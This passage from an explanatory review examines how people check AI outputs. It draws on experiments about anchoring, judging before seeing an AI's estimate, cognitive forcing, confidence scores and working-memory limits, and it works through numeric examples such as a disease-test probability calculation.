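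How far people move towards an estimate varies between tasks. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. At 54%, the loan officer's gap would be only 18 points and the error would pass. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment with pathologists, a time limit increased the AI's influence. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) had proposed giving people more time, on the hypothesis that they would then move further away from the AI's answer, provided they knew enough to give a different one.

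### Judgements of guilt before and after AI support

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of seeing the estimate before or after judging. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read about three crimes. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

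The 76 people in the AI-first group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The 74 people in the judge-first group gave their own judgement and then saw the rating, which they could confirm or change. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

| Share of participants who were correct | Judge-first group | AI-first group |
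|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI rating wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement in both cases with a correct AI rating | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Decision to confirm or change the wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The upper two rows compare people who had not yet seen the AI's rating with people who had. The 35.1% looks low partly because participants had to be right twice. If the two cases were equally hard and independent, it would correspond to about 59% for each, not far from the 66.2% for the third case. Under the same assumptions, the AI-first group was right about 79% of the time when the rating was correct. Wrong ratings thus hurt people more than correct ratings helped them.

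The last row is the most relevant to oversight because it shows how people answered after seeing the wrong rating. In the judge-first group, 49 people judged correctly before seeing the rating, but only 32 gave the correct answer afterwards. The remaining advantage over the AI-first group was not statistically significant.

Only 10 people in the judge-first group and 15 in the AI-first group accepted the wrong rating unchanged, so 32 and 35 respectively must have settled on "medium". If any departure from the rating counts as an objection, the detection rates were 86% and 80%, but many of these people chose a compromise instead of the answer that the witnesses supported. Counting only objections would therefore greatly overstate how well they checked the rating.

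The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements and asked participants to judge the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the rating was wrong, participants who judged before seeing it gave an average of 18 if the witnesses suggested innocence and 80 if they suggested guilt. Those who saw the rating first gave averages of 28 and 71, so the wrong rating moved their judgements by about ten points. When the rating was correct, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the benefit from the first experiment did not reappear.

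Judging first again did not stop the AI's wrong ratings from affecting people's final decisions. After seeing the ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first gave the correct answer in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the ratings first.

Experiments with numerical risk predictions have produced mixed results on whether people should make their own judgment before seeing the estimate. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) discusses a similar online experiment on the risk of re-arrest, whose investigators concluded that results were similar whether participants first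 judged before or after seeing the estimate. Green and Chen's result is an average over right and wrong estimates, so it does not show how well participants caught errors.

### Cognitive forcing

Asking for a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the technique to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation. A hospital might require doctors to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. These measures act at the moment of decision, unlike courses on common biases, which rely on doctors remembering the lessons later.

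In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and recommended replacements, with an explanation. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs made participants click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise.

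When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. Without any AI, they did so 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all questions, accuracy was nearly the same, at 57% with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right.

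Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for judging before seeing the AI's answer. But the improvement is for the three forcing designs pooled, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. Waiting 30 seconds might work as well as committing to an answer. If so, the benefit comes from thinking longer rather than from recording one's own answer.

Participants, however, rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. The more they trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of wrong suggestions that received a fully correct answer, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

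### A heart-sound AI with declining reliability

A medical trial gives the clearest evidence against relying on a prior judgement. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them all as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the participants saw the AI's label before hearing each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the label and could change their answer.

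The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, another sign that the system had failed.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every label was wrong and accuracy therefore equals the detection rate. Random guessing would have rejected 50% of these wrong labels. The group that judged first rejected 52%, and the group that saw the AI first rejected 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the group that judged first would reject more.

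The difference between 52% and 65% in the last block is uncertain. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the paper reports no separate test of the last one. With 24 people in each group and a wide spread of results, the 12.5-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The trial is therefore good evidence that judging first did not help these doctors, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

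In the judge-first group, the accuracy of the doctors' initial, unaided judgements did not decline over the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than their accuracy with the AI. These doctors gave up some of their correct answers. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led the doctors to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

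The AI displayed a label rather than a probability for each sound, so the trial tests the effect of a displayed estimate only indirectly. Reliability also always fell in the same order. The mismatched pictures make it impossible to say which fault produced the results in the last block. Doctors in a hospital would also have other information about the patient.

### When the checker's own judgement is weak

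Judging before seeing the estimate makes a disagreement visible but doesn't show who is wrong. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, an AI classifies 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, the AI will be right and the doctor wrong 24 times, and the reverse will happen three times. Deferring to the AI would therefore be correct in 24 of the 27 disagreements. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, the doctor will be right in three out of four disagreements and should keep their first judgement.

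The doctor's own answers are the same in both situations, but the AI's accuracy has changed. A doctor who still believes the 96% figure will give up correct answers for what seems a good reason. More frequent disagreement could reveal the fault. In this example, the doctor and the AI would disagree in 27% of cases at first, in 50% once the AI was right only half the time, and in 75% if it was always wrong. But the doctor would have to count the disagreements and know their own accuracy well enough not to blame themselves.

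Judging first should therefore work best when checkers have good evidence and know that it is good. Agudo and colleagues' two experiments are consistent with this. In the first, where some witness statements were ambiguous, 43% of the judge-first group gave the correct final answer against a wrong rating. In the second, with clearer statements, 31.3% were right in all three cases, or about 68% per case if the cases were independent. Clearer evidence may have made people more willing to keep their answers, although the experiments also differed in their participants and cases.

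Experience could have the same effect. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. They also cite a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision-support system contradicted it. In the heart-sound trial, however, accounting for work experience and self-rated listening skill did not change the results.

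Seeing the system's output first can even help when the system is better than the checker and usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored higher than physicians working without it, so agreeing with it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence about how well physicians catch its errors.

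Everett and colleagues also found that the order can affect the AI's output. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 48% of the judge-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. A physician who has made a mistake may then see it repeated in the AI's output and mistake this for independent confirmation. To avoid this, the system has to complete its analysis before it receives the checker's answer.

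## Confidence scores shown beside an answer

The doctors in the heart-sound trial were given only the AI's advertised accuracy, 96%, which was the same for every recording. A confidence score for each label might have shown them which labels to doubt, but only if the scores tended to be lower when the AI was wrong. Confidence scores can match a system's accuracy on average even if they are no lower for its errors.

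### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, giving 80 of its answers a confidence score of 90% and the other 20 a score of 60%. Eight answers in each group are wrong. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 72 of the 80 answers (90%) and 12 of the 20 (60%) are correct.

A checker with little time might inspect only the 20 low-confidence answers out of 100, which contain eight of the 16 errors. If they spot 80% of the errors in the answers they inspect, they will catch 6.4 on average. A checker who inspects all 100 answers but spots only 60% of the errors, perhaps because of tiredness, will catch 9.6. Inspecting only the low-confidence answers is more efficient, catching about one error for every three inspections instead of every ten, but it misses all eight errors in the high-confidence answers.

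Because the scores are already perfectly calibrated, solving this problem requires better discrimination, which is a system's tendency to give its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* calls this metacognitive sensitivity and measures it with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are useless for finding errors, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one. In the example, the AUC is about 0.68.

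A system's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a system gets 84 of 100 answers right. If it scored every answer 84%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5. Scores of 70% for every right answer and 65% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a checker who knew the pattern could use them to find all 16 errors without reading any answers.

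Calibration is also easier to improve than discrimination. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, developers can often improve calibration after training by converting the scores with a formula, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. A conversion that keeps the scores in the same order cannot change the AUC. A checker who learns from experience that a system's scores run too high can mentally adjust for this, but the adjustment doesn't reveal which high-scoring answers are wrong.

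### How a score changes the criterion

Even a checker who inspects every answer can use the scores to decide how much evidence to require before objecting. Suppose that without the scores, the checker flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Among the 80 answers scored at 90%, the checker will flag 4.8 wrong answers and 14.4 right ones, so a flagged answer has a 75% chance of being correct. Among the 20 answers scored at 60%, the checker will flag 4.8 wrong answers and 2.4 right ones, so a flagged answer has only a 33% chance of being correct. A vague suspicion therefore justifies rejecting a low-confidence answer but not a high-confidence one. A checker who has found a definite mistake, such as a wrong sum, can ignore the score.

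A sensible checker who sees the scores will therefore use a stricter criterion for flagging answers scored 90% and a looser one for answers scored 60%. Suppose the checker now flags 40% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones when the score is 90%, and 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones when it is 60%. At both scores, d′ is still about 1.1, so the checker is no better than before at telling wrong answers from right ones.

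| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 8 at 90% confidence | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Errors caught, of 8 at 60% confidence | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| All errors caught, of 16 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Right answers flagged, of 84 | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| Correct judgements, of 100 | 76.8 | 82.3 |

The checker's accuracy rises by more than five points, but the detection rate stays at 60%, so the whole gain comes from fewer false alarms. Over all 100 answers, d′ rises from about 1.10 to 1.36 because the checker now combines their own evidence with the scores.

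The checker also misses more of the high-confidence errors. If these errors are the most harmful, the display could do damage even though accuracy and overall sensitivity both improve. Researchers can tell whether this happens only if they report detection rates separately for high-confidence and low-confidence errors.

### Showing and hiding the score

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who did not. They asked 135 online workers to sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each photograph, participants chose a category, saw the AI's suggestion, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Each participant worked with one of three AI classifiers: one less accurate than the average person, one about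 as accurate, and one more accurate.

Sixty-six participants saw the AI's confidence in each category as a shade of green, darker for higher confidence. The other 69 saw only the AI's first choice highlighted, always in the same green.

Showing confidence scores raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier, lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, and made no significant difference with the middle one. For people who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, these changes would mean an accuracy of about 73% with the best classifier and 64% with the worst.

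Participants who saw the best classifier's confidence scores were also less likely to change their first answer, while those who saw the other two classifiers' scores were more likely to change it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the best classifier's scores helped people keep their own answer when the classifier's confidence was low. The worst classifier had the poorest calibration, so its scores may have misled people into following it. But it was also the least accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether low accuracy or poor calibration caused the harm.

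These results cover final accuracy and changes of answer. They do not show how well people caught errors, because the paper does not report responses to right and wrong suggestions separately.

The display also showed participants alternatives to the AI's first choice, along with the confidence score. If the first choice was "cat" but "dog" had a fairly dark shade too, a participant could see a plausible alternative that would otherwise have been hidden. This could improve the final answer without changing how people judged the first choice. The groups were also small, with 20 to 24 people for each combination of classifier and display. The statistical analysis adjusted for how distorted the photographs were, but not for how accurate the participants had been before seeing the AI's suggestion.

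### Scores with better discrimination

*Beyond Accuracy* reports an experiment that controlled accuracy and discrimination separately. The 110 online participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own answer. They were shown the correct answer after each of the 100 animations, so they could learn how informative the scores were.

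The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five simulated AIs. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.99. The groups working with these four were right 53% to 57% of the time before seeing the AI's answer. Their final accuracy rose with the AUC, from 67% to 78%.

A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99. Participants who worked with it also reached 78%, significantly better than those with the more accurate AIs that had AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. An AI's lower accuracy matters less when people can recognise most of its mistakes from its scores.

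The paper does not report detection rates, but its mathematical model shows what they would be for an ideal user. Suppose this person has the same chance, p, of being right on every question, and the AI has an overall accuracy of θ. The person should use the AI's answer only when its score implies a chance of being correct that is at least p. Let d be the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, measured on a log-odds scale in units of their spread. The person then sets aside these shares of the AI's answers:

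wrong answers: Φ(r + d)

right answers: Φ(r)

where r = [logit(p) − logit(θ)] / d − d / 2

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and Φ is the inverse of the function z used to calculate d′, so it turns a position on the bell curve back into a rate. If setting an answer aside counts as an objection, the two shares are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the person's d′ is exactly d. People therefore need evidence of their own to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the score does.

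The table applies these formulas to a person who is right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 66% of the time. The last column gives participants' actual accuracy.

| AUC of the scores | Ideal detection rate | Ideal false-alarm rate | Ideal final accuracy | Observed final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 67% |
| 0.76 | 51% | 17% | 71% | 69% |
| 0.89 | 73% | 13% | 76% | 73% |
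| 0.99 | 93% | 4% | 82% | 78% |

With uninformative scores, the ideal user never objects, because the AI is more accurate than they are and nothing distinguishes its errors from its correct answers. As the scores better separate the two, the ideal user catches more errors. False alarms first rise from zero to 17%, because the user has a reason to object to some answers, and then fall to 4%. Participants came within a few points of the ideal accuracy, so they probably caught more errors when the scores were more informative, although the experiment did not measure this directly.

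Every participant saw a score, so the experiment does not test whether displaying one helps. The AI with an AUC of 0.50 comes closest to a no-score condition because its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but such scores could still distract people. The AI gave only a colour and a score, so participants could not inspect any reasoning. People who can read through a calculation have another way to find mistakes, but a high score might discourage them from using it.

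### Confident suggestions that are wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, looked separately at how people responded to right and wrong suggestions. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for half the puzzles. A phrase described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

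For eight puzzles, the AI was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. For seven, it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. It was moderately confident about the remaining five. The paper calls the AI's confidence calibrated in the eight puzzles and miscalibrated in the seven, but calibration is strictly a property of a set of answers. The difference between these puzzles is closer to discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Nobody told participants how reliable the confidence phrases were.

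The suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where confidence matched correctness and by 2 points on the seven where it did not. Most of the 20-point gain must have come from accepting correct suggestions, because a wrong suggestion cannot supply the right answer, and rejecting one gains nothing if the participant's own answer was also wrong. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that participants became similarly better at detecting errors.

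Fregosi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from participants who had solved a puzzle correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion from an AI. They compared the odds of giving up the correct answer with the odds of keeping it. The ratio was 0.46 when the AI's confidence was high and 0.14 when it was slight. Since both ratios are below 1, most of these participants kept their correct answers, but high confidence made them more likely to give them up.

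When participants were wrong and the AI was right, most rejected its suggestion if it came with low confidence. The corresponding ratio of rejections to acceptances was 5.96 when the AI was slightly confident and 0.53 when it was highly confident. Low-confidence phrases seem to have made participants readier to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. This helps only if low confidence is more common among wrong suggestions than among right ones.

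The ratio for giving up a correct answer did not rise steadily with confidence. It was 0.07 for moderately confident suggestions, lower than for slightly confident ones. The puzzles themselves may explain this, because each puzzle appeared with the same suggestion and confidence phrase for every participant. If the puzzles with highly confident wrong suggestions also had especially tempting wrong answers, some of the apparent effect of confidence would come from the puzzles. The puzzles were also very hard. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of them unaided, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so relatively few participants had a correct answer to give up.

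All participants saw confidence expressed in words rather than numbers, so the results may not carry over to percentages, which people interpret in different ways. Fregosi and colleagues mention that earlier researchers treated 75% as high confidence in one experiment and medium confidence in another.

### Giving good predictions too little weight

Confidence scores are meant to prevent both missed errors and unnecessary objections. Tatasciore and Loft, who study automated advice in safety-critical work, call accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse." When someone is checking an output, misuse is a missed error and disuse is a false alarm. Several experiments have found a lot of disuse, even when the AI was more accurate than most of the people using it.

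In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and estimated the probability of disease, sometimes with an AI's own estimate on the screen. The AI ranked patients by risk more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimate reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own judgement. In their model, the ideal weight on the AI's evidence is 1. The radiologists gave it a weight of 0.26, and gave their own judgement 0.87. At a weight of 0.26, when the AI's prediction should have led radiologists to multiply the odds of disease by ten, they multiplied them by only about 1.8.

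If the radiologists had only given the AI's prediction too little weight, they would still have been better off, because their estimates would have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of average improvement to the radiologists' other mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the probability at 60%. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives 40%. Since 40% is well above 10%, the radiologist may take it as further evidence of disease and raise their estimate. But if the AI usually gives a higher figure for a shadow like this, its 40% is a reason to lower the estimate.

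This may explain why the effect of the AI depended on how certain its prediction was. The displayed probability was the AI's output rather than a separate confidence score, though a figure near 0% or 100% also indicates confidence. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the AI's figure also made them less accurate when they had already been confident that a disease was absent. These results are again averages over right and wrong predictions.

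In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues found that people relied too little on AI when detecting lies, a task people do very badly. They asked 373 participants to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and surgery were truthful. A simulated AI rated each account from −50 (a confident judgement that it was a lie) to +50 (a confident judgement that it was true), and participants answered on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

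The accurate AI's ratings had an AUC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that it rated a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen lie. Participants who saw those ratings had an AUC of 0.76 for their own, so they would have done better by copying the AI. With the less accurate AI, participants had an AUC of 0.57 and the AI 0.54, which was not a significant difference.

Loconte and colleagues also report that participants departed further from the AI's judgement when it was more confident, especially when it called an account a lie. A tendency to believe the accounts could produce much of this effect, even if confidence did not put people off. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every account +25 would be 20 points away from both a weak judgement of truth (+5) and a strong one (+45), but 30 points away from a weak accusation of lying (−5) and 70 points away from a strong one (−45). The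 participants' departures followed a similar pattern, and people are known to lean towards believing what they are told. Participants clearly did not ignore the AI, since they did much better with the accurate one, but they could still have leaned towards believing the accounts.

The experiment had no group without confidence ratings and no separate results for the AI's wrong judgements. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 shows that participants' changes did more harm than good overall, but participants may still have corrected some errors. Many also misjudged their own ability. On a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (the participant was better), people who worked with the accurate AI gave an average rating of about 6. Participants who rated themselves more highly relative to the AI departed further from its ratings.

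### Knowing one's own chance of being right

People need to know how likely they are to be right themselves before they can decide whether an AI's score of 75% should override their own judgement. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) measured this by asking 732 people to look at 160 photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 of them saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. Participants knew that the AI was well calibrated, and that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

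Seeing the AI's probability raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Even so, 68% of participants with access to it did worse than they would have by following it every time. Working alone, almost 80% of people were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 11 points.

People with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, having confidence that was one standard deviation better calibrated increased the benefit by 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability who were aware of it benefited most.

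Caplin and colleagues also analysed the photographs separately according to whether the AI was right. Less confident participants did relatively worse when the AI was wrong, and more confident participants did relatively worse when it was right. This is consistent with underconfident people missing more of the AI's errors and overconfident people raising more false alarms. Training checkers to be more confident might therefore help them catch more errors but also lead them to object needlessly more often, unless their new confidence is justified. However, the researchers did not vary participants' confidence, so other differences between participants could have contributed to the results.

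### Alignment with the checker's own confidence

A score that is calibrated over all cases may not be calibrated for the cases that a particular checker finds suspicious. In the example with 100 answers, 90% of the high-confidence answers were correct, but only 75% of those that the checker flagged. This difference is not a defect in the score, because the checker's suspicion adds information that rightly lowers the chance of a correct answer. Problems arise when a person's confidence and the system's confidence cannot be combined in this way.

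Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call the required property "alignment". If neither the AI's nor the person's confidence that an event will occur falls, the actual chance of the event should not fall either. They measure misalignment by the largest fall in that chance that breaks this rule.

Suppose an AI gives a 55% chance of drawing a red card from each of two piles. One pile is 65% red and the other 45% red, so the AI is right on average and therefore calibrated. A player sees some cards from each pile. If the sample from the 65% pile looks redder, the player will correctly be more confident of drawing red from that pile. But if the player happens to see mostly black cards from the 65% pile and mostly red cards from the 45% pile, they will be more confident of red from the pile where it is 20 points less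 likely. The AI's confidence is the same for both piles, so it doesn't correct this mistake, and a player who sensibly trusts both sources will bet on the wrong colour.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez turned this into an online game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. One group saw an unbiased sample, another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure, and a third saw one that pointed the wrong way, as in the example. The AI's figures were calibrated in all three groups. The largest alignment failure was 6 points in the unbiased group, 10 in the exaggerated group,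 and 20 in the misleading group.

When participants' first guess was not the better bet, the share who switched to the better one was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. But the researchers varied alignment by changing the cards, which also changed the quality of participants' own evidence. The gap therefore reflects both alignment and differences in how and when the cards misled people.

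A fourth group, which provides a better test, saw samples biased in the same misleading way as the poorly aligned group's. For this group, the researchers used data from 302 other players to adjust the AI's figures, aiming to make them correct on average both overall and at each level of the players' own confidence. The adjustment reduced the largest alignment failure from 20 points to 12. Participants made the better final bet about two percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

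For a checker, the benefit when the first guess was right is more relevant, because it means fewer people abandoned a good judgement after seeing the AI's figure. The game still does not measure error detection, since a 55% chance of red is not an error when the card turns out to be black. It also had many players with the same kind of evidence. To adjust a confidence score for radiologists or auditors in the same way, developers would need records of how confident these professionals were before they saw the score, along with the correct answer in each case.

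## Working memory while checking a calculation

Checkers need working memory to calculate their own figure before comparing it with the displayed one. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* describes working memory as a workspace in which people maintain, update and manipulate information during complex mental activities. Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head uses it to hold the 15 from the units while they add the tens. Working memory holds information for the seconds or minutes that a single check takes, and doesn't store how often a program was wrong last week.

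Working memory holds about four chunks when people cannot rehearse, according to research cited by Conklin, Gao and North (2026) in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. A chunk is anything that memory handles as one unit, so the digits 1, 4, 9, 2 can be four chunks, or one to someone who recognises the year Columbus first sailed to the Americas. According to *Regulating Memory Use*, researchers traditionally treated capacity as a limit on storage, but recent evidence also ties it to the control of attention, including the ability to resist distraction. Someone checking a calculation needs both storage and attention control, because they have to remember a subtotal and keep working towards their own answer while the screen shows a different one.

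Psychologists study these limits in two ways. One is to measure how much each person can hold in working memory, called their span, and compare people with high and low spans. The other is to increase the load on working memory by having people remember something else during the task, such as a string of letters. Adding a load gives better evidence of cause because researchers can assign it at random, whereas people with different spans may also differ in education or motivation.

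### A disease test, step by step

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy people. A patient tests positive, and a program displays an 80% chance that they have the disease. The correct figure is about 7.8%. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2020) quote a breast-cancer screening version of this problem in *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, with 9.5% in place of 9.6%, which also gives about 7.8%.

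A checker who redoes the calculation goes through these steps.

| Step | Result | Figures to keep for later |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill and test positive: 80% of 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| People who are healthy: 100% − 1% | 99% | 0.8%, 99% |
| People who are healthy and test positive: 9.6% of 99% | about 9.5% | 0.8%, 9.5% |
| Everyone who tests positive: 0.8% + 9.5% | about 10.3% | 0.8%, 10.3% |
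| Share of positives who are ill: 0.8 ÷ 10.3 | about 7.8% | 7.8%, to compare with the display |

The last column never contains more than two figures, which seems well within a limit of four chunks, but the checker also has to remember the plan, including which total to divide by. Multiplying 9.6% by 99% mentally produces more subtotals to remember, and if the three original percentages are no longer in view, the checker has to remember those too. Writing the subtotals on paper helps, but the checker still has to know which ones to work out.

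The wrong output, 80%, is the probability that an ill patient tests positive. It has been confused with the correct answer, the probability that a patient who tests positive is ill, which also depends on how rare the disease is and how often healthy people test positive. A checker who glances back at the problem will see "80%" and may mistake it for confirmation.

The calculation is easier with counts of people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 95 test positive. That makes 103 positive results, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is 8 ÷ 103, or about 7.8%. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They already reflect the rarity of the disease, so the calculation needs only one addition and one division.

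The counts also let the checker quickly reject the 80% without working out the correct answer. Only 10 people in the thousand are ill, but more than 100 test positive, so most of those who test positive must be healthy.

This shortcut doesn't catch every mistake. A program that divided the 0.8% by the 9.5% of people who are healthy and test positive, rather than by all 10.3% who test positive, would display 8.4%, which is still consistent with most positives being healthy. To catch this error, the checker has to reach the last step and know which total to use. Scarce working memory should therefore reduce the checker's chance of catching the 8.4% more than the chance of catching the 80%, provided that the checker thinks of the shortcut.

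### Memory span, memory load and the form of the numbers

Yin and colleagues tested how working memory affects people's ability to solve problems like this one. They first measured the memory spans of 120 Chinese college students, who judged whether equations were correct while trying to remember words. The researchers dropped 48 students who had been interrupted or had judged fewer than 85% of the equations correctly. They divided the other 72 into a high-span group, who recalled an average of 54 of the 60 words, and a low-span group, who recalled an average of 44.

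Each student then solved five probability problems, with the numbers given as either percentages or natural frequencies. They could work on paper, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the right one. The high-span group solved more problems than the low-span group, and students given frequencies solved more than those given percentages. Format accounted for more of the variation in scores than span did, as measured by η² (0.25 for format and 0.10 for span).

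Frequencies significantly helped the high-span group but not the low-span group, which would surprise anyone who sees frequencies as an aid for people with limited memory. Yin and colleagues conclude that frequencies make the structure of the problem clearer, but that people still need enough working memory to use it. The low-span students did score somewhat higher with frequencies. There were only 36 of them across the two formats, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

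In their second experiment, Yin and colleagues varied the load on students' working memory. They analysed the results of 124 of 136 new students, each of whom solved two problems. Some students had nothing extra to remember. Others saw a string of letters such as AGRCWO before the problems and had to keep it in mind, either to recognise it afterwards (a low load) or to recall it (a high load).

Scores were best with no load and worst with a high load. Frequencies improved scores significantly with no load or a low load, but the two formats did not differ significantly under a high load. One sentence in the paper's abstract suggests that students with a high load did best with frequencies, but the statistical tests and the discussion contradict it.

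The experiment shows that a memory load can cancel the benefit of a clearer format. A load may also hurt performance with percentages, but the experiment could have missed this because students did poorly with percentages even without a load, so their scores had little room to fall. Small effects were also hard to see because each student had only two problems and could score only 0, 1 or 2.

These students solved problems without being shown an answer to check. Working memory load could affect checking less than solving, because a checker can reject 80% without being able to calculate 7.8%. It could also affect checking more, because a student who has no answer must keep working, while a checker can approve the one on the screen.

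### A reminder that fails under load

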